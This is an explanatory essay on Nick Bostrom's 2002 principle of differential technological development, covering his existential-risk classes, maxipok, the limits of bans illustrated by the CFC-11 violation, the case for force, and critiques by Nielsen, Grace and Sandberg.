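# Differential Technological Development: The 2002 Statement and Its 2014 Restatement

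## The 2002 paper and its proposal to change the order of technologies

Differential technological development is a principle about the order in which to develop new technologies. Its advocates would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, so that protections are in place before the dangers they guard against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the principle in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its prospects. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, credits the paper with the term but not the concept. Bostrom restated the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and changed some of the advice he drew from it.

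Bostrom spends most of the 2002 paper defining a category of risk, sorting it into four classes, listing scenarios under each and judging their combined likelihood. He discusses what people should do only in the ninth and last section, where the proposal to change the order of technologies takes up five paragraphs.

### From a conference talk to a journal article

Bostrom first presented the material in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. According to the listing in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), the event took place on 20–22 April 2001 and the talk was subtitled "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". The audience had come largely to hear about molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build a wide range of structures with atomic precision. According to the institute's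 schedule, its chairman, Eric Drexler, opened both full days with an overview of nanotechnology and information technology.

A written version followed within weeks. Bostrom (2001) announced it on 12 May in a post titled *Existential Risks*. The abstract described approaches that "maximize the probability of a favorable outcome", a phrase close to the rule of thumb that ends the published paper. In a note to Foresight, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom described the text as an expanded version of his talk, wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper, and pointed out that he had given particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology.

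Bostrom had made the substance of the proposal public before the journal article, in Nanotechnology Now's December 2001 interview *Nick Bostrom*. He recommended regulating dangerous uses of molecular nanotechnology until adequate defences existed, and meanwhile accelerating beneficial technologies such as nanotechnological "active shields" and surveillance. He did not use the term "differential technological development" in the interview.

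The peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published Bostrom's paper as its ninth volume. According to Oxford's research archive, the article dates from 1 March 2002 and Bostrom was then at Yale. Mark Walker (2002), the journal's editor, announced the volume a week later in *New Issues of JET*. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came between the paper's first draft and its publication. In one passage, Bostrom calls for a larger share of defence budgets to go to counter-terrorism, civil defence, the monitoring of epidemics and stocks of antidotes. He explains in a footnote that he wrote the passage before the attacks, that United States priorities had since moved in the direction he advocated, and that he thought they should move further.

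### Which risks count as existential

Bostrom describes the size of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Global means all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the event would affect each person in the group, and it is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from or cope with an endurable loss. A terminal loss kills them or irreversibly cripples their chance of living the life they aspire to. Probability is the best current subjective estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. Scope and intensity together make a grid of six cells, and he gives an example for each cell except the global and terminal one.

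| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X: existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

Bostrom's subject is the cell marked X, existential risk. He defines this as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures where people survive. The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. These would be horrible but endurable on this scheme. Bostrom also classes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as endurable, though he allows that it might be terminal for the cities most likely to be hit.

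Because Bostrom uses subjective probability, a technology can pose an existential risk before anyone has established that it could do the harm. He counts the first atomic test as the first man-made existential risk because there was some concern beforehand that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but the people who had to decide did not. Likewise, no one has yet established that any of the future technologies he discusses could cause an existential catastrophe.

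The journal version of *Existential Risks* gives several reasons why such risks are hard to manage. Nobody can learn from a first failure, so societies have to anticipate the threat and bear the moral and economic costs of prevention in advance. Institutions and habits of fear developed around smaller disasters and may respond badly to existential ones. Safety from extinction is a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. Counting the welfare of future generations multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how heavily one discounts the future. The first reason bears most directly on the order of technologies, because remedies for existential risks, unlike those for ordinary hazards, have to come before the first accident.

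Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes and takes their names partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the definitions depend on the word "posthumanity", which he uses to mean a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater physical and intellectual capacities and much longer lives than ours.

- **Bangs.** Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, by accident or by design. Someone might release replicators, hypothetical microscopic machines that copy themselves from material in the natural environment, and these might eat up the biosphere.
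- **Crunches.** Human life goes on, but something permanently prevents it from developing into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse after using up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach, and the survivors might never climb back.
- **Shrieks.** Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. A stable and intolerant world government might allow only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain.
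- **Whimpers.** A posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps them only in minuscule amounts. Competition among minds that can copy themselves almost instantly might favour those that spend nothing on play or other unproductive pursuits, until no others remain.

Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs, but they matter to his policy argument because one type is "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves so difficult that it never happens. A civilisation that stopped developing for good would therefore already have suffered an existential disaster, and he concludes that without technology there would be no chance of avoiding one. This rules out a general halt and leaves the question of the order in which technologies should be developed. He acknowledges that the conclusion follows from how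 he defined the category. A reader who thinks humanity could flourish indefinitely at roughly its present level has no reason to call a permanent plateau a catastrophe, and would need other grounds for opposing a halt.

### The 25% judgement

How likely is a disaster of any of these kinds? Bostrom describes two ways to approach the question. The direct way is to take each specific failure, assign it a probability, and subtract the sum from one:

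P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The subtraction is exact only if each p is the probability that its disaster is the one that happens, so that no two overlap. The indirect way starts from general features of the world, such as the absence of any sign of other civilisations. This absence suggests that at least one step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation visible across space is extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, the outlook is bad. Bostrom thought that evolutionary biology was consistent with the step being behind us, and that the argument from the absence of other civilisations gave at most subtle hints.

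Bostrom does not carry out the subtraction. He ranks the scenarios roughly by likelihood and offers the ranking of bangs as a basis for discussion more than as a firm assertion. His subjective opinion is that setting the total probability of an existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He did not calculate this figure and attaches no deadline to it, so it should not be read as a forecast for the century. He adds that even a probability of about 1% would be enough to take the subject seriously, given what is at stake.

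His claim about the source of the danger has more support. Over a couple of centuries or less, the greatest existential risks appear to come from the activities of advanced civilisations, and the scenarios he ranks highest in each of the four classes are of that kind. The exceptions he lists are the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, an asteroid or comet impact, hostile aliens, and the catch-all entries for unforeseen risks. An impact large enough to end human life would probably need a body more than a kilometre across, and more likely three to ten. Bodies of a kilometre or more strike the Earth about once every half a million years.

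Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that such hazards are unlikely to wipe them out in the next two hundred. Bostrom gives this argument only limited weight because observers will always find themselves on a planet that escaped sterilisation, however common sterilisation is, so a record of survival may be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. He rests his claim on the survey of particular risks and leaves open whether the indirect arguments add to it. If he is right, most of the danger lies in things people have yet to build, and people have at least some control over when they build them.

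### Six recommendations, with the proposal fourth

From the survey Bostrom draws what he calls tentative recommendations for ethics and policy:

1. Raise the profile of existential risks, through research and public debate. He remarks that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly.
2. Create a framework for international action, because a law in one country, or even in most, does little if others forge ahead.
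3. Retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action, including force against a state that refuses to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere.
4. Pursue differential technological development.
5. Support programs that directly reduce specific risks, such as the mapping of near-Earth objects or independent review of hazardous physics experiments.
6. Adopt a rule of thumb for moral action that he names maxipok.

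He defines the fourth as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while accelerating that of beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". Beneficial technologies include protective ones, which reduce the hazards of other technologies or of nature, and the word "especially" gives these priority. He gives examples of dangerous technologies but does not define "dangerous". He also does not say who should do the retarding and accelerating. He writes that "we" can affect the rate of development, to an extent that depends on how one defines "we".

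Bostrom begins his five-paragraph discussion by claiming that a ban on a commercially attractive technology would probably fail, and that for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. He then defines differential technological development and applies it to nanotechnology and biotechnology. In nanotechnology, he argues, defences should be in place before many independent powers can attack. In biotechnology, work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics should advance while work on biological weapons is delayed. He considers advances that help attack and defence equally neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them, in which case he sees them as an advantage.

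He then discusses technologies that would help against many threats at once, including superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He wants it developed early, preferably before advanced nanotechnology, despite its own dangers. The fourth paragraph adds intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance, though a footnote acknowledges that dictators could use surveillance too. The last paragraph turns from technology to peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper. He still sets priorities here, noting that a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risks but very little difference if spent on world peace.

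### Maxipok, the goal behind the proposal

The sixth recommendation, Maxipok, provides the standard for judging the order in which technologies are developed. It tells people to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any outcome without an existential disaster. Applied to the fourth recommendation, it means that the best order is the one most likely to avoid such a disaster, regardless of profit or convenience. Bostrom can therefore recommend delaying a useful technology whose arrival would be dangerous, or speeding up a risky one that would make others safer.

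Bostrom contrasts maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. There are existential risks that no one can remove. For example, a change in the state of empty space that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could reach the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case of every action, so under maximin people should do whatever would be best if extinction were about to happen. Bostrom says this means everyone should start partying. Maxipok avoids this problem because it compares probabilities, and most actions make survival slightly more or less likely than the alternatives do.

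The rule gives no reason to prefer one disaster-free future to another. Bostrom presents it as a rule of thumb, since there are moral objectives besides preventing global disaster. He still argues that reducing existential risk should take priority when people act out of concern for humankind as a whole, because an existential disaster would be such an enormous loss.

Bostrom also raises a difficulty for any policy of delay. If much of what makes a posthuman future desirable is that people now alive get to share in it, then a safe transition that came eighty years late would itself be an existential disaster, a shriek, unless there were a breakthrough in life extension or the dead were widely frozen for later revival. On that view, the roughly 150,000 deaths each day are part of a disaster already under way, and maxipok would count against slowing some of the technologies that the fourth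 recommendation might hold back. He calls this a profound problem about value and does not try to resolve it.

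## Deciding whether a ban would be enough

The most direct way to deal with a dangerous technology is to forbid it. If a ban could keep the technology out of everyone's hands for good, it would not matter whether defences came first. Bostrom thinks that governments can rarely achieve this, and his argument has four steps:

1. If a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing it.
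2. Governments can ban it anyway, but in today's world they would find it exceedingly difficult to make the ban completely watertight.
3. For some technologies a leaky ban does the job. For others, a single breach could be fatal to everyone.
4. Governments therefore cannot count on a ban where one breach would be fatal. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and potentially the order in which they arrive.

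Bostrom limits the second step to a world with many autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Many autonomous powers make a ban incomplete because a law binds only the countries that pass it. Paying the others to sign a treaty might fail, since each could hold out for a better offer. Materials and plants matter because inspectors can look for them. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes or large, easily identifiable plants, whereas molecular nanotechnology might require neither.

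A ban is more likely to work where these conditions do not hold, and the conditions can change. Bostrom recommends developing surveillance technology, partly because it would make necessary regulation easier to enforce. His second step is therefore a claim about a certain type of technology in 2002, and a reader could accept it while expecting bans to work better later.

The fourth step depends on who "we" are, which Bostrom doesn't specify. A government can fund, license and prohibit research within its borders. A foundation can only choose what to fund, and a scientist can do little more than turn down a project and try to persuade colleagues.

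### Leaks that are fatal and leaks that are tolerable

Bostrom gives no figures for how often bans fail, but some invented ones help to explain the third step. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone breaches a ban, and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance that the ban survives fifty years is 0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 0.61. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

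1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If a single breach would cause extinction, a ban that is 99% reliable each year still leaves a 39% chance of extinction within fifty years.

Now suppose the ban covers a chemical that destroys ozone, and producers evade it every year, releasing 1% of what they would have released without it. If the damage is proportional to the amount released, the harm is about 1% of what it would have been, so most people would call the ban a success even though a breach is certain.

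The length of time also matters. The table gives the chance of at least one breach for two levels of reliability, using the same invented assumptions.

| Yearly chance of a breach | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A ban that only has to last ten years, until a defence is ready, is much safer than an equally strict ban that has to last a century. Temporary restrictions can therefore be worthwhile even when a single breach would be fatal, provided somebody uses the time to build the defence. The table probably overstates the safety of long bans, because it holds the yearly risk constant. Bostrom expects proliferation to become extremely hard to stop once many people share a secret or a technology, so the yearly risk would tend to rise.

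### The ozone example and the CFC-11 leak

Bostrom mentions ozone-destroying chemicals as a case in which "imperfectly enforceable regulation may be all we need". He does not elaborate, but a large violation discovered sixteen years later tests this claim.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for most uses by 2010. One of these, CFC-11, was used mostly in insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006. But air measurements from remote sites, reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018), showed that its concentration fell only about half as fast after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which pointed to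 new emissions in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia.

Researchers estimated that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, to about 25% above the 2002–2012 average. Atmospheric simulations confirmed that emissions had increased, but indicated that changes in air circulation might account for as much as half of the apparent rise. Leaks from old foam and demolished buildings seemed too small and too gradual to explain the rest, so the researchers concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

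The extra 13 gigagrams a year was about 4% of peak emissions, which were about 350 gigagrams a year in the late 1980s. This understates the violation because foam holds most of the gas for years before releasing it. In a follow-up paper, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimated that unreported production averaged between 25 and 100 gigagrams a year from 2013 to 2018. That is roughly 7% to 29% of the peak emission rate, well above the 1% in the invented example.

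After the 2018 paper, China inspected factories and announced stricter enforcement. Global emissions fell by 18 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to 52 gigagrams, about the same as the 2008–2012 average. Reductions in eastern China accounted for around 60% of the fall compared with 2014–2017, with a wide margin of error. NOAA (2021), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, identified Shandong and Hebei provinces as the main Chinese sources. Inspectors had found only small amounts of illegal production relative to the measured emissions, so enforcement was imperfect even though it apparently worked.

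The violation added between 90 and 725 gigagrams to the CFC-11 stored in foam and equipment, and this gas will keep escaping. Even so, Montzka and colleagues calculated that if the decline lasts, the unreported production will add less than 2.5% to the chlorine that other gases put into the atmosphere. In an announcement by CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol" and said the treaty appeared to have passed it.

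Researchers have continued to find emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* notes initial signs of ozone recovery but also unexpected sources of CFCs. According to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, the region was still emitting about 7.6 gigagrams a year of carbon tetrachloride, another such chemical, more than a decade after countries were supposed to have phased out the uses that release it. The treaty still allows factories to use carbon tetrachloride as a raw material, so the figure alone does not prove illegal production.

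The CFC-11 case supports Bostrom's view of ozone-destroying chemicals. Producers violated the ban for about five years before anyone published the evidence, yet the ozone layer's recovery stayed broadly on course. Scientists could measure the gas in the air, the damage grew slowly, and governments had time to respond. A ban on replicators would have none of these advantages, because the first breach might leave nobody alive to respond.

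### Why Bostrom rejects a general halt

If bans on particular technologies don't fully work, a government might try to stop technological development altogether. Bostrom rules this out because his definition of existential risk counts permanently halting it as a disaster.

Only a permanent halt is a disaster by this definition. A pause of a few years or even decades would not permanently curtail humanity's potential, so Bostrom needs other reasons to oppose one. One practical reason is that a voluntary pause would leave development to the countries that ignored it. A pause that nobody could ignore would require an authority powerful enough to overrule every state. Bostrom's list of possible existential disasters includes a world government that permanently stops progress and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent rebellion. An authority strong enough to enforce a general halt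 might be able to make it permanent.

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had proposed something narrower in *Wired* in April 2000. His article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. In a press report posted by IATP, a policy institute, Joy describes his solution as "relinquishment", meaning that people should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. He thought verifying such restraint in the three fields would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

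The inventor Ray Kurzweil disagreed in *Promise and Peril* (2000), arguing that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better response. Bostrom cites Joy's article for drawing attention to the risks but does not discuss relinquishment. His position falls between Joy's and Kurzweil's. Like Kurzweil, he doubts that anyone can prevent a commercially attractive technology, but he still wants to delay the dangerous ones.

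Joy's precedent is weak evidence against Bostrom's first step. When the United States gave up biological weapons, a single government abandoned arms that had no civilian market. Companies in many countries would want to sell the products of genetic engineering, and a code of ethics restrains only the scientists who follow it. Joy's proposal has the advantage of acting before there are dangerous results to contain. Bostrom himself finds it hard to see how anyone could contain the results of open research in biotechnology or nanotechnology, however dangerous. But Joy's proposal would require scientists to recognise dangerous knowledge before they had it, and medicine might need the same knowledge.

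### Force as a last resort

In his third recommendation, Bostrom considers what other countries should do if a single breach would be fatal and one state refuses to regulate. He imagines that a leading laboratory has built an assembler, the basic machine of molecular nanotechnology. Experts can already predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a reliable defence. Designs for replicators may be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers of their own.

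Bostrom predicts that in this situation the technology would soon reach "rogue nations", hate groups and perhaps eventually lone psychopaths, and that one of them would destroy the biosphere. He argues that the only option is to stop assemblers from spreading until the world has deployed reliable countermeasures. Countries could allow some uses of assemblers rather than ban them, as long as the limits were effective and came with thorough monitoring. If a country refused to join, other states would first try to persuade it, and if that failed they would threaten or use force.

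Bostrom acknowledges that intervening in a country to stop it from developing a dangerous technology would violate its sovereignty, which he says states should not do lightly. He argues that developing the technology without adequate regulation is an act of aggression, because it endangers everyone else more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would. The intervention should be no greater than necessary, and it might be right to compensate the population, since most people would bear little responsibility for their leaders' choices. He wants people to debate the moral question in advance, because democracies find it hard to act without public support and the first visible demonstration of the danger might itself be the catastrophe.

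Force would serve the same purpose as slowing a technology, by more extreme means. The restrictions are temporary, meant to keep the dangerous use from arriving before the defence. Unless somebody is building that defence, the restrictions have no natural end, and the chance of a breach accumulates as it does in the table above. Bostrom's third and fourth recommendations depend on each other because the delay gives people time to develop the defence, which then allows the restrictions to end.

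The scenario is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's claim that watertight bans are exceedingly difficult, because the temporary limits would have to be very nearly watertight. Force could overcome a state's refusal to cooperate, but it would do little about a hidden laboratory. His best reply would be that control is easier to maintain briefly, while few laboratories have an assembler, than permanently.

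A harder problem is that Bostrom's example justifies the attack by assuming everyone can predict that offence will be much easier than defence. Real governments would have to judge this from disputed evidence about machines that did not yet exist, and a mistake could start a war over a harmless technology. Bostrom does not explain who should judge or how certain they should be. He concedes in a note that publicly advocating particular positions at particular times may itself have consequences, which further complicates the strategy.

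### The objection that restraint has worked

Nielsen finds Bostrom too dismissive of bans. He points out that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also questions whether commercial potential makes a technology unstoppable. Opposition to nuclear power did not end the industry, but he finds it plausible that it stopped or considerably delayed some kinds of nuclear technology with large commercial potential. Opponents did this mostly without a legal ban, by making development so expensive that companies explored far fewer designs than they might have.

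Nielsen anticipates the reply that a technology too expensive to develop has no large commercial potential, so the example does not count. He answers that public sentiment and other outside forces can radically change a technology's commercial potential. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's first step. If the step covers only technologies that remain profitable after every attempt to discourage them, it is nearly true by definition and gives little guidance about what to discourage. But if it covers technologies that would be profitable without opposition, nuclear power may be a counterexample.

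Nielsen also gives an example of a technology that has been slow to spread. The company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has used this to restrict sales to China. He thinks it could take competitors well over a decade to catch up. This case doesn't contradict Bostrom's claim, which he limited to technologies that do not need large manufacturing plants or rare materials.

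Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives a longer list of examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues against the idea that technology follows an inevitable path, an idea she relates to the technological completion conjecture in *Superintelligence* (2014). She lists technologies that she guesses are economically valuable and that seem to have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. She also mentions the scientists who organised a moratorium on early recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and then agreed on guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

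Bostrom worries that less scrupulous countries will go ahead when others hold back, but Grace notes that countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar restrictions. As far as she knows, they barely pursue human genetic modification, even though no explicit agreement between them forbids it and it could make them more competitive. She also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but by her account nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial disease was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

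Grace suspects that people who dismiss restraint are treating finite quantities as if they were zero or infinite, assuming that a temporary delay is worthless and that a regulation which misses some projects achieves nothing. She argues that even a short delay gives researchers more time to work on safety and gives politics and public opinion a chance to change. She also objects to vague talk about what "we" should do, because if one group has no good options, another may, and people can try to persuade it.

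Bostrom's text already allows for much of this. His fourth recommendation is to slow dangerous technologies, so evidence that people have slowed profitable ones supports it. He also accepts imperfect regulation where some breaches are tolerable, which covers most of Grace's examples. In one of them, a scientist in China breached the restriction by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos that became babies, and the authorities imprisoned him. The restriction survived because the breach affected only a few people. If the technology had been a replicator, that one breach could have been enough to make the restriction fail.

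The first step of Bostrom's argument is his claim that preventing a commercially valuable technology is probably impossible. He supports this with no historical cases and does not consider that public opposition could reduce a technology's commercial value. Grace's and Nielsen's examples do not refute him, since most involve delay or partial restraint and some of the technologies may yet spread. But they do suggest that he underestimated how much people can delay a technology without a watertight ban.

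Grace's examples also raise a problem for anyone who wants to slow some technologies and speed up others. She argues that regulators can slow a broad field without understanding it well, whereas speeding up something specific may require understanding. But slowing a field indiscriminately can hold back protective technologies along with dangerous ones. Her first example is medical research, where she reports that the United States Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people worldwide each year.

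## Sorting technologies into dangerous, protective and neutral

To slow some technologies and speed up others, people need a way to tell them apart. Bostrom defines neither danger nor protection in the 2002 paper, but he discusses his examples in enough detail to suggest his criteria.

### Five tests for danger

The tests below are a reconstruction. Bostrom never lists them, but each comes from a reason he gives for worrying about a particular technology.

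1. The technology could cause a disaster that is both global and terminal.
2. A single release or attack could be enough to cause that disaster.
3. People could develop the technology in secret, because it needs no rare materials or large plants.
4. Attacking with it is easier than defending against it.
5. Once the knowledge has spread, nobody can take it back.

Whether the outcome could be global and terminal determines how much is at stake. The other four tests concern the chances of preventing it.

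Bostrom does not know whether an all-out nuclear war would exterminate humankind, but he writes that being unable to rule this out is enough to make such a war an existential risk. Scientists do not know the climatic effects well, and even if some people survived at first, civilisation could collapse.

The test of concealment has some historical support. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviews attempts to restrict technologies and finds that bans can work when the technology needs infrastructure that is large, expensive and visible. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. In the 1990s, for example, the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but computer code was too easy to move across borders. Sandberg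 adds that bans also work better when few people want the technology, which may be why the bans on human reproductive cloning have held.

The table applies the five tests to four of Bostrom's examples.

| Test | Replicators | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-destroying chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global and terminal outcome | Yes | Yes, for a contagious and very lethal virus | Possible in an all-out war | No |
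| One release could be enough | Yes | Yes, for the same kind of virus | No | No |
| Easy to conceal | Probably | Probably | No | For a few years |
| Attack easier than defence | Probably | Possibly | Bostrom does not say | Does not apply |
| Knowledge beyond recall | Yes | Yes | Yes, but inspectors can control the materials | Yes, but scientists can measure the emissions |

Replicators meet every test, which is why Bostrom returns to them so often. They could feed on dirt, and they could destroy the biosphere by eating it, poisoning it, burning it or blocking out the sunlight. He writes that a destructive replicator "seems considerably easier to develop" than an effective defence. This is an engineering forecast, since nobody has built either.

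Biological weapons vary more. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so one release could kill many people but not everyone. Bostrom worries about an engineered virus with long latency, high virulence and high mortality. He cites an accident in Australia as evidence that such a virus might be possible and that the knowledge would get out. Researchers there were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, and instead made a form of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published their results in the open literature. The virus doesn't affect humans, but Bostrom reports a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

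A technology can be dangerous without meeting all five tests. Nuclear weapons fail the tests of single release and concealment, but Bostrom still treats nuclear war as an existential risk. Sandberg thinks we were lucky with nuclear weapons. Before the physics was known, there was no reason to rule out a chain reaction that someone could start with household ingredients, and he thinks such a recipe could very plausibly have ended civilisation if it had become widely known. A technology's place in the table can also change. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) quotes a passage from a 2019 paper in which Bostrom advises people not to work on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Bostrom doesn't give his reason in the passage, but a likely one is that laser enrichment might need smaller plants, which would be easier to hide.

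Bostrom classes the thinning of the ozone layer as endurable, so ozone-destroying chemicals do not meet the most important test for a dangerous technology, but he still thinks governments should regulate them. He seems to use "dangerous" in two ways, a narrow one for threats to humanity's whole future and a wide one for anything seriously harmful. In the 2019 version of the principle, which Nielsen also quotes, he makes this explicit by asking people to retard "dangerous and harmful technologies, especially ones that raise the level of existential risk". Under that wording, ozone-destroying chemicals are included but have lower priority.

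### Designs and uses instead of whole fields

The tests work poorly on a whole field of research. Bostrom notes that nanotechnology has huge potential for medicine, the environment and the economy, and he describes several ways to build microscopic machines that could not cause a catastrophe by accident. Engineers could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a rare chemical that does not exist in the wild, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. Such a machine would not meet the test of a global and terminal outcome, even if it came from the same laboratories as one that did.

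It is therefore better to sort designs and uses than fields. But Bostrom also explains why a safe design may not stay separate from a dangerous one. It is technically possible to use nuclear technology only for reactors, which cannot destroy the planet. In practice, it has been hard to keep the same knowledge from producing weapons and an arms race, and he expects armed forces to use nanotechnology in a similar way. Sorting a design also requires considering what other people are likely to do with it.

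The tests identify a technology's hazards, but deciding whether to delay it also requires comparing them with the hazards it would remove. Superintelligence could cause a global and terminal disaster, but Bostrom still wanted it early because he thought it would reduce other risks.

### Slowing development or slowing implementation

The principle's name refers to development, but Bostrom's definition refers to retarding and accelerating the "implementation" of technologies. Development is finding out how to make something, and implementation is making it, distributing it and putting it to use.

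The word "implementation" adds a useful requirement for protective technologies, because a defence that exists only in a laboratory protects nobody. Sandberg gives the example of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without a code from using an American nuclear weapon. The government ordered them in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them and took many years to adopt them fully, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. If so, the country had developed the safeguard without really implementing it.

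For dangerous technologies, the same word may make the definition too narrow. Read literally, the definition would allow scientists to work out how to make a weapon as long as nobody built it. That may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, since a person who knows the physics still needs the materials. It is a poor policy for viruses, because once the instructions for making one are public, it may be too late to slow the use of that virus.

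His examples suggest that he did not mean the word so narrowly. In biotechnology, he wants to delay the "development (and proliferation)" of biological warfare agents, and just before the definition he mentions the order in which technologies are "developed and implemented". The 2019 version uses "development" in both halves. A sensible reading is that people should intervene at the latest stage at which they can still keep control. For nuclear weapons, that stage is the production of fissile material. For an engineered virus, it may be the decision to start the research.

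Sandberg's survey gives a reason to think early intervention is practical. Researchers usually work openly in organisations that want to obey the law, and they depend on funding and reputation, so a ban affects them more than it affects criminals who already have the technology. However, he also points to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people are rarely aware of a technology when they could influence it most. Stopping research early therefore requires judging danger when there is least evidence for it.

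### Three kinds of protection

A test for whether a technology is protective also has to be inferred from Bostrom's examples. The simplest is that a technology is protective if it reduces a serious risk and helps defenders more than attackers. The second condition follows from his rule, discussed below, that advances which help both sides equally are neutral.

Bostrom recommends three kinds of protection. One is defence against a particular threat, such as vaccines and sensors against disease, or a system of machines that would destroy replicators. These defences are directly linked to the threat. For example, a sensor that detects a pathogen earlier gives doctors more time, and it is fairly easy to say how the sensor might fail.

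Sandberg divides what he calls "safemaking" technologies differently from Bostrom. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a fossil-fuel power plant. Defensive technologies reduce the damage without changing the risky technology, and Sandberg gives seat belts as an example. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, like the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals. Bostrom mentions vaccines and safer designs for nanotechnology but doesn't discuss substitutes, although a substitute might remove the commercial demand that he thinks makes bans so difficult.

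Bostrom's second kind of protection is technology that would help against many threats at once. Besides superintelligence, he names intelligence augmentation (improving human mental abilities), information technology and surveillance. He argues that these technologies could make people smarter, individually and collectively, and make necessary regulation easier to enforce. He concludes that there is a "strong prima facie case" for pursuing them "as vigorously as possible".

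This case is weaker than the one for vaccines. Sandberg thinks people judge a protective technology best when its effects are mainly direct, and less well when it works through a series of indirect effects or is a general-purpose technology with an unpredictable mix of good and bad uses. Information technology is highly general. Sandberg lists the internet, encryption and human enhancement among the technologies whose net value people still dispute. Bostrom's broad aids are hard to sort because people can use them for almost anything.

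Bostrom concedes in a footnote that intelligence enhancement could make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions, just as someone can use a hammer to crush a skull. But he adds that "unmixed blessings are hard to come by" and that on balance the technologies still seem well worth promoting.

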